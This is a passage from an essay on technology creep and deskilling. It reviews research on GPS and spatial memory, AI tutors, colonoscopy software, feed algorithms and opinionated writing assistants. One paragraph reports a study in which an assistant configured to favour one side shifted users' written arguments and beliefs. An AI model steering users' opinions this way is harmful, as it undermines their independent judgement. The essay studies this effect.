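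The example also shows that much of the concern about abilities is practical. Nobody ever loses the chip, so nobody needs the skill it replaces. Anyone who objects to the chip itself must think, like Dreyfus and Kelly, that finding one's own way is worth doing for its own sake. Frischmann and Selinger instead object to what comes after the chip, so their reply succeeds only if their argument about creep does.

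### Creep and slippery slopes

Creep is the gradual spread of a technology or practice to new uses, each step made easier by the one before. Frischmann and Selinger's main example is GPS (p. 39). People first accepted it for finding their way in cars, then got used to phones that constantly collect their location, and now use apps that share their location with friends. Frischmann and Selinger think a friend-finding app would have been much harder to sell if it had been the first use of GPS.

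They also imagine a school whose pupils already wear activity watches (p. 40). The school board proposes sensors that measure attention from brain activity, at first only for the older children who have used the watches. Later the sensors would map each child's brain activity and feed the results into teaching software. Parents who would have refused this last step at the start might agree to it after several years of smaller changes.

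The economist Richard Thaler rejects slippery-slope arguments like this one. In *Nudge*, he and Sunstein call the slippery slope the weakest argument against nudging, because it relies on speculation about later steps and avoids the costs and benefits of the policy at hand. In the essay "Fear of Falling", Thaler points out that the same argument can be used against anything. For example, people have opposed letting women or gay people into the military by predicting some awful consequence. He wants each proposal judged on its merits.

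Frischmann and Selinger agree that many slippery slope arguments are bad. A good one, they say, specifies a plausible mechanism that leads from each step to the next and explains why that mechanism deserves attention (p. 39). They prefer the term "slippery-sloped path" (pp. 41–42). In their account, the pursuit of efficiency, productivity and happiness pulls society down the path, while cultural resistance and public institutions slow it down. The path becomes slippery when people grow used to a technology and stop deliberating about it. They add that a path is hard to leave once society has built around it.

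This answers Thaler's objection in principle, since the merits of a proposal include its likely effects on later decisions. But Frischmann and Selinger offer little evidence that the mechanism is strong. Their claim about friend-finding apps is a guess about what would have happened in different circumstances. Their book also contains cases in which people rejected a further step or reversed an earlier one. Camera phones were already common when Google launched its camera glasses, but the glasses still made some people so angry that they called the wearers "Glassholes" (p. 83). The Navy returned to celestial navigation, though it had planners whose job was to think about losing a war, and ordinary consumers have nobody to think about such risks for them.

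The GPS history also mostly concerns the spread of tracking, which doesn't establish that people will hand over more and more of their abilities. Someone may let her friends see where she is and still want to choose her own words when she writes to them. The argument gives good reason to ask what a new device will make easier, but much less reason to expect that people who accept a navigation chip will end up automating their minds.

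### Friction, and what to ask of AI

If habit leads people to delegate more and more, an obvious remedy is to make some things harder. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, argue that the drive to remove friction from digital systems does hidden harm to basic human capabilities. They want regulation to restore some friction, for example by delaying social media posts. Frischmann and Vardi (2025), in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design*, propose abolishing one-click contracts and requiring companies to have evidence that customers understood the important terms.

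Friction of this kind can make a person take part again, but a delay alone teaches her nothing. A GPS device that waited ten seconds before showing the route would only annoy most drivers, while one that first asked them to guess the route would give them some practice. Designers of AI systems face the same choice. Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps* reports that Frischmann helped organise a workshop on keeping people mentally engaged when they make decisions with AI systems.

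In *Move Slow and Upgrade* (2026), Selinger and the lawyer Albert Fox Cahn argue for gradual, evidence-based improvement over disruption. In an interview about the book (Hendrix 2026, *In Age of Disruption, a Defense of Incrementalism*), Selinger says that language models should give no advice at all. They should help people find information and think of options, but let people make their own decisions. He gives the example of a professor who asks a model about going on the job market. The model lists the professor's options without asking whether someone with a secure post should be looking for a new one.

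This complaint wouldn't apply to a model that did ask about the secure post, so it is a poor reason to ban advice permanently. The argument from dynamic costs would still apply, because someone who always receives good advice may get little practice in deciding. But that argument would also count against Selinger's alternative, because thinking of the options is a large part of making a decision, and a person who leaves that to a model is outsourcing too.

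Selinger also describes students who ask for a five-point summary instead of reading the book. They hear that employers want people who put AI first, they fear for their jobs, and they feel they need the highest grades they can get. He doesn't think they are lazy or looking to cheat. When their teachers tell them they will need foundational knowledge later, the students answer that they don't have time to acquire it. They already know about the dynamic cost and accept it under pressure. Adding friction to the software would slow them down, but it would not change what they believe employers want.

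## What studies show about lost skills and steered choices

In their introduction, Frischmann and Selinger complain that claims about technology dehumanising people "remain untested" because the public considers them alarmist. Researchers have since tested parts of both their arguments. The argument about abilities depends on the claim that people who rely on a tool get worse at doing the task without it, and the one about control depends on the claim that a tool's provider can shift what its users think or choose.

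### Taxi drivers and GPS

Sunstein's remark that GPS is "anti-developmental" relies on a study by the neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire and colleagues (2000), *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers*. They compared brain scans of 16 licensed male taxi drivers in London with scans of 50 men who did not drive taxis. The drivers had typically spent about two years memorising the city's streets to get their licences. The hippocampus, a part of the brain that people use to remember places, was larger at the back and smaller at the front in the taxi drivers. The longer a man had driven a taxi, the larger the back of his right hippocampus tended to be.

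Sunstein inferred that as GPS spreads, people will no longer undergo this change and will be unable to find their way alone. The study can't support that inference, because Maguire and colleagues did not compare people who used GPS with people who didn't, and they measured the size of brain regions, not skill at navigating. The men in their comparison group had never memorised London and had normal brains. At most, the study suggests that years of intensive practice change the brain, and an ordinary driver who buys a GPS device would never have practised that much without it.

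In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, had used GPS in their lives, then tested them in two virtual mazes without it. In one maze, eight paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and boulders in the distance. The drivers had to find objects at the ends of the paths and later draw a map. Those with more GPS hours drew somewhat worse maps (a correlation of −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). GPS hours accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in map scores and had no clear relation to how quickly people learned either maze.

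One session can't show whether GPS use came before the poorer maps. About three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers came back. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most in map drawing (a correlation of −0.52) and in one part of the other maze test (−0.68), after allowing for their earlier scores and GPS use. The claim about lost skills depends on evidence of change over time, which this follow-up provides, but only from very few people. The plausible range for the larger correlation is −0.91 to −0.10, and the correlation in another part of the same test was close to zero.

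Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS probably caused the decline. They argue that if people had used it to make up for a poor sense of direction, heavy users should have rated their own sense of direction lower, and they didn't. But these ratings did not predict scores in the eight-path maze, and in the other maze people who rated themselves highly made more mistakes on part of the test. So people could have been using GPS more because they were getting worse at navigating, without rating themselves any lower.

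The research as a whole gives a weaker and more mixed picture. In *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), Miola, Muffato and colleagues reviewed 23 studies found by December 2022 and combined the results of 18. GPS use correlated at −0.18 with knowledge of one's surroundings and at −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction. Its correlation with wayfinding, or getting to a destination, was 0.07, with a range from −0.28 to 0.41. The wayfinding figure is little use for judging lost skills because most of the experiments behind it measured people while they were using GPS.

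The results on GPS use and knowledge of surroundings differ by type of study. All five correlational studies found that heavier GPS users knew less. Six experiments compared people who explored a place using GPS with people who used a map, asked for directions or had no help. Two found that the GPS users learned less, two found no difference, and two found that the GPS users did better on at least one measure. If GPS itself caused most of the correlation, the experimental results should be more consistent. Perhaps people who navigate badly use GPS more, although a short experiment might miss an effect that takes years to develop.

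Only two of the 23 studies followed people over time. One was Dahmani and Bohbot's. In the other, Fajnerová and colleagues compared people who had used GPS for three months with people who had not. They found no difference in judging directions or finding the way, but Miola and colleagues rated the experiment's risk of bias as high.

A 2025 study, *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, found that heavier GPS users rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of navigation. One explanation is that they had learned to find their way before GPS became common. Children who grow up with GPS don't get that earlier practice, so it should harm their navigation skills most. But Miola and colleagues left out studies of children, so their figures don't show how large that harm is.

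### AI assistants

The effects of AI assistants are easier to test than those of habitual GPS use, because researchers can decide who gets an assistant and then take it away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, and published the trial in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only textbooks and notes. The trial ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

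Pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the control group during practice, but 17 per cent lower in an exam without AI. Pupils with GPT Tutor did even better in practice, and about as well as the control group in the exam. GPT Tutor's hints prevented most or all of the loss, but didn't leave pupils better at mathematics than a textbook would have. The trial's main limit is that it covered a few topics at one school. It also measured a failure to learn something new rather than the loss of an existing skill.

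*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised online experiments with American adults. In two, people worked through fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and half or slightly more of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so those people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions.

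| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone, control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Part of the large gap in the first experiment came from how participants were screened. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment they corrected this with a pretest that everyone took without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance.

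In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about as many as the control group. This seems to agree with the result for GPT Tutor, but here people chose how to use the assistant. Those who never used it solved 89 per cent, well above the control group. Neither group had help from an assistant, so the people who chose not to use it were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start, in ways the pretest missed. The Turkish trial is stronger evidence for hints because the researchers decided who got them.

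Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a loss of persistence, since wrong answers carried no penalty. They suggest that after a few instant answers, ordinary effort starts to feel slow. Each use of the tool would then make the next more attractive, which would be a mechanism for creep. But the participants had used AI for only about ten minutes and took the test immediately afterwards. They also earned the same whether they tried or not, so some may have skipped questions out of annoyance at losing the assistant.

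### Doctors who already had the skill

A colonoscopy study comes closer to testing whether people lose an ability they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced software for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that the doctors did without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, with a plausible range for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

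This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed at the same time. The gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group had more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. The lack of data on time is a more serious worry. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against blaming AI alone. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies after the software arrived, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

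Okumura and colleagues (2025) found no such decline. They followed doctors at a single centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who initially found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients got better even without the software, and the others did not change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but points out that the software's developers were part of the research team and that none of the doctors was a beginner. Three years is a much better test of lasting harm than three months. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether experienced doctors lose any skill.

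Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic, from basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention. They expect people who hand over a skill completely to learn it less well or to lose some of it. They are less worried about basic abilities, because training barely changes them. Practice on a memory task, for example, mostly makes people better at that task. But schooling does seem to raise basic abilities modestly, so the researchers leave open what many years of relying on AI might do, especially to young children. The evidence so far supports the fear that people will lose particular skills much more than the fear that they will become unable to think.

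### Feeds and suggested words

In January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week. Adam Kramer, who worked there, and two academic colleagues described the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Facebook hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. Control groups lost a similar number of posts at random. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Counting words is a crude way to measure feelings. Facebook did not ask these users whether they wanted to take part. Kramer and his colleagues treated users' click to accept the company's data policy as consent.

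In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes directly in an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy up or down in their feeds. People who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of it felt about two points colder. The participants were volunteers, and ten days is too short to tell whether such changes last or add up.

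Piccardi and colleagues did the reordering themselves, so their experiment shows what a platform could do. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on some questions, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but those who switched it off did not move back. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the chronological feed. The finding fits Frischmann and Selinger's worry better than the small shifts in mood on Facebook do, because the influence continued after the algorithm was switched off. It doesn't show that the company intended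 the result.

Software that suggests words can have a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants argued for that side more often, and their answers to a survey afterwards also leaned towards it. Whoever instructs a writing assistant can apparently influence what its users believe as well as what they write, though the change in belief may have been brief, since the survey came straight after the writing.

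### Clark's reply

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (Nature Communications, 2025), Clark repeats his view that people naturally build tools into their thinking, and says they should judge the threats and promises of AI with this in mind. He takes the threats seriously, describing a future in which wisdom suffers and human creativity becomes "all but obsolete" (quoted in a critical UnHerd column). But he thinks weaker performance by the unaided brain may be "the careful husbanding of our own on-board cognitive capital" rather than a loss.

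On this view, a brain has limited resources and benefits from saving them when something outside it can reliably do the work, so an exam without the tool tests only part of the thinker. Colonoscopy trials offer some support for this. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with the software and 36.7 per cent without it. A patient has more reason to care about the first figure than about how the doctor would do alone, as long as the software is available that day, but in Poland it was unavailable on some days.

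Clark also wants people to learn when to trust an AI system and when not to. This is sensible advice, but it gives us more reason to worry about lost skills. A doctor who can no longer spot an adenoma will not notice when the software misses one, and a pupil who never learned the mathematics can't check the chatbot's answer. Clark's reply also doesn't answer the argument about control, since a company can still adjust the tool.

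The column in UnHerd objects that Clark regards thinking mainly as a way to predict events and solve problems. This leaves out abilities people value in themselves and each other, such as quick wit or knowing a poem by heart. Knowing the poem has this value even if AI could have found it. The column adds that people who lose their critical faculties may no longer be able to tell which problems are worth solving.

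Better data could settle much of this dispute. Cash and colleagues list questions that longer studies could answer, including what happens over decades, whether children are more vulnerable, and whether occasional refresher training preserves a skill. Researchers could also find out how often tools fail and whether people notice. But even complete data would not settle whether people should mind being unable to cross a city without a phone.

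Gillett and Heersmink (2019) argue in *How navigation systems transform epistemic virtues* that GPS can weaken memory, perception, attention, intellectual autonomy and intellectual carefulness, and that this is undesirable in itself. They also connect knowing one's way around with well-being and feeling at home. Researchers can test that connection, but not the judgement that the loss is bad in itself. On their view, an autonomous thinker finds the right balance between relying on others and thinking for herself. They propose that GPS devices point out features of the surroundings at important turns, and that users get into the habit of evaluating the information the device gives them.

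Whether an ability is worth keeping also depends partly on what else it makes possible. Liu and colleagues argue that people who never master fractions can't go on to algebra, although a machine can do both. If they are right, even someone who cares only about how well people think with their tools has a reason to teach children fractions. It is harder to find a similar reason for learning to navigate by the stars.
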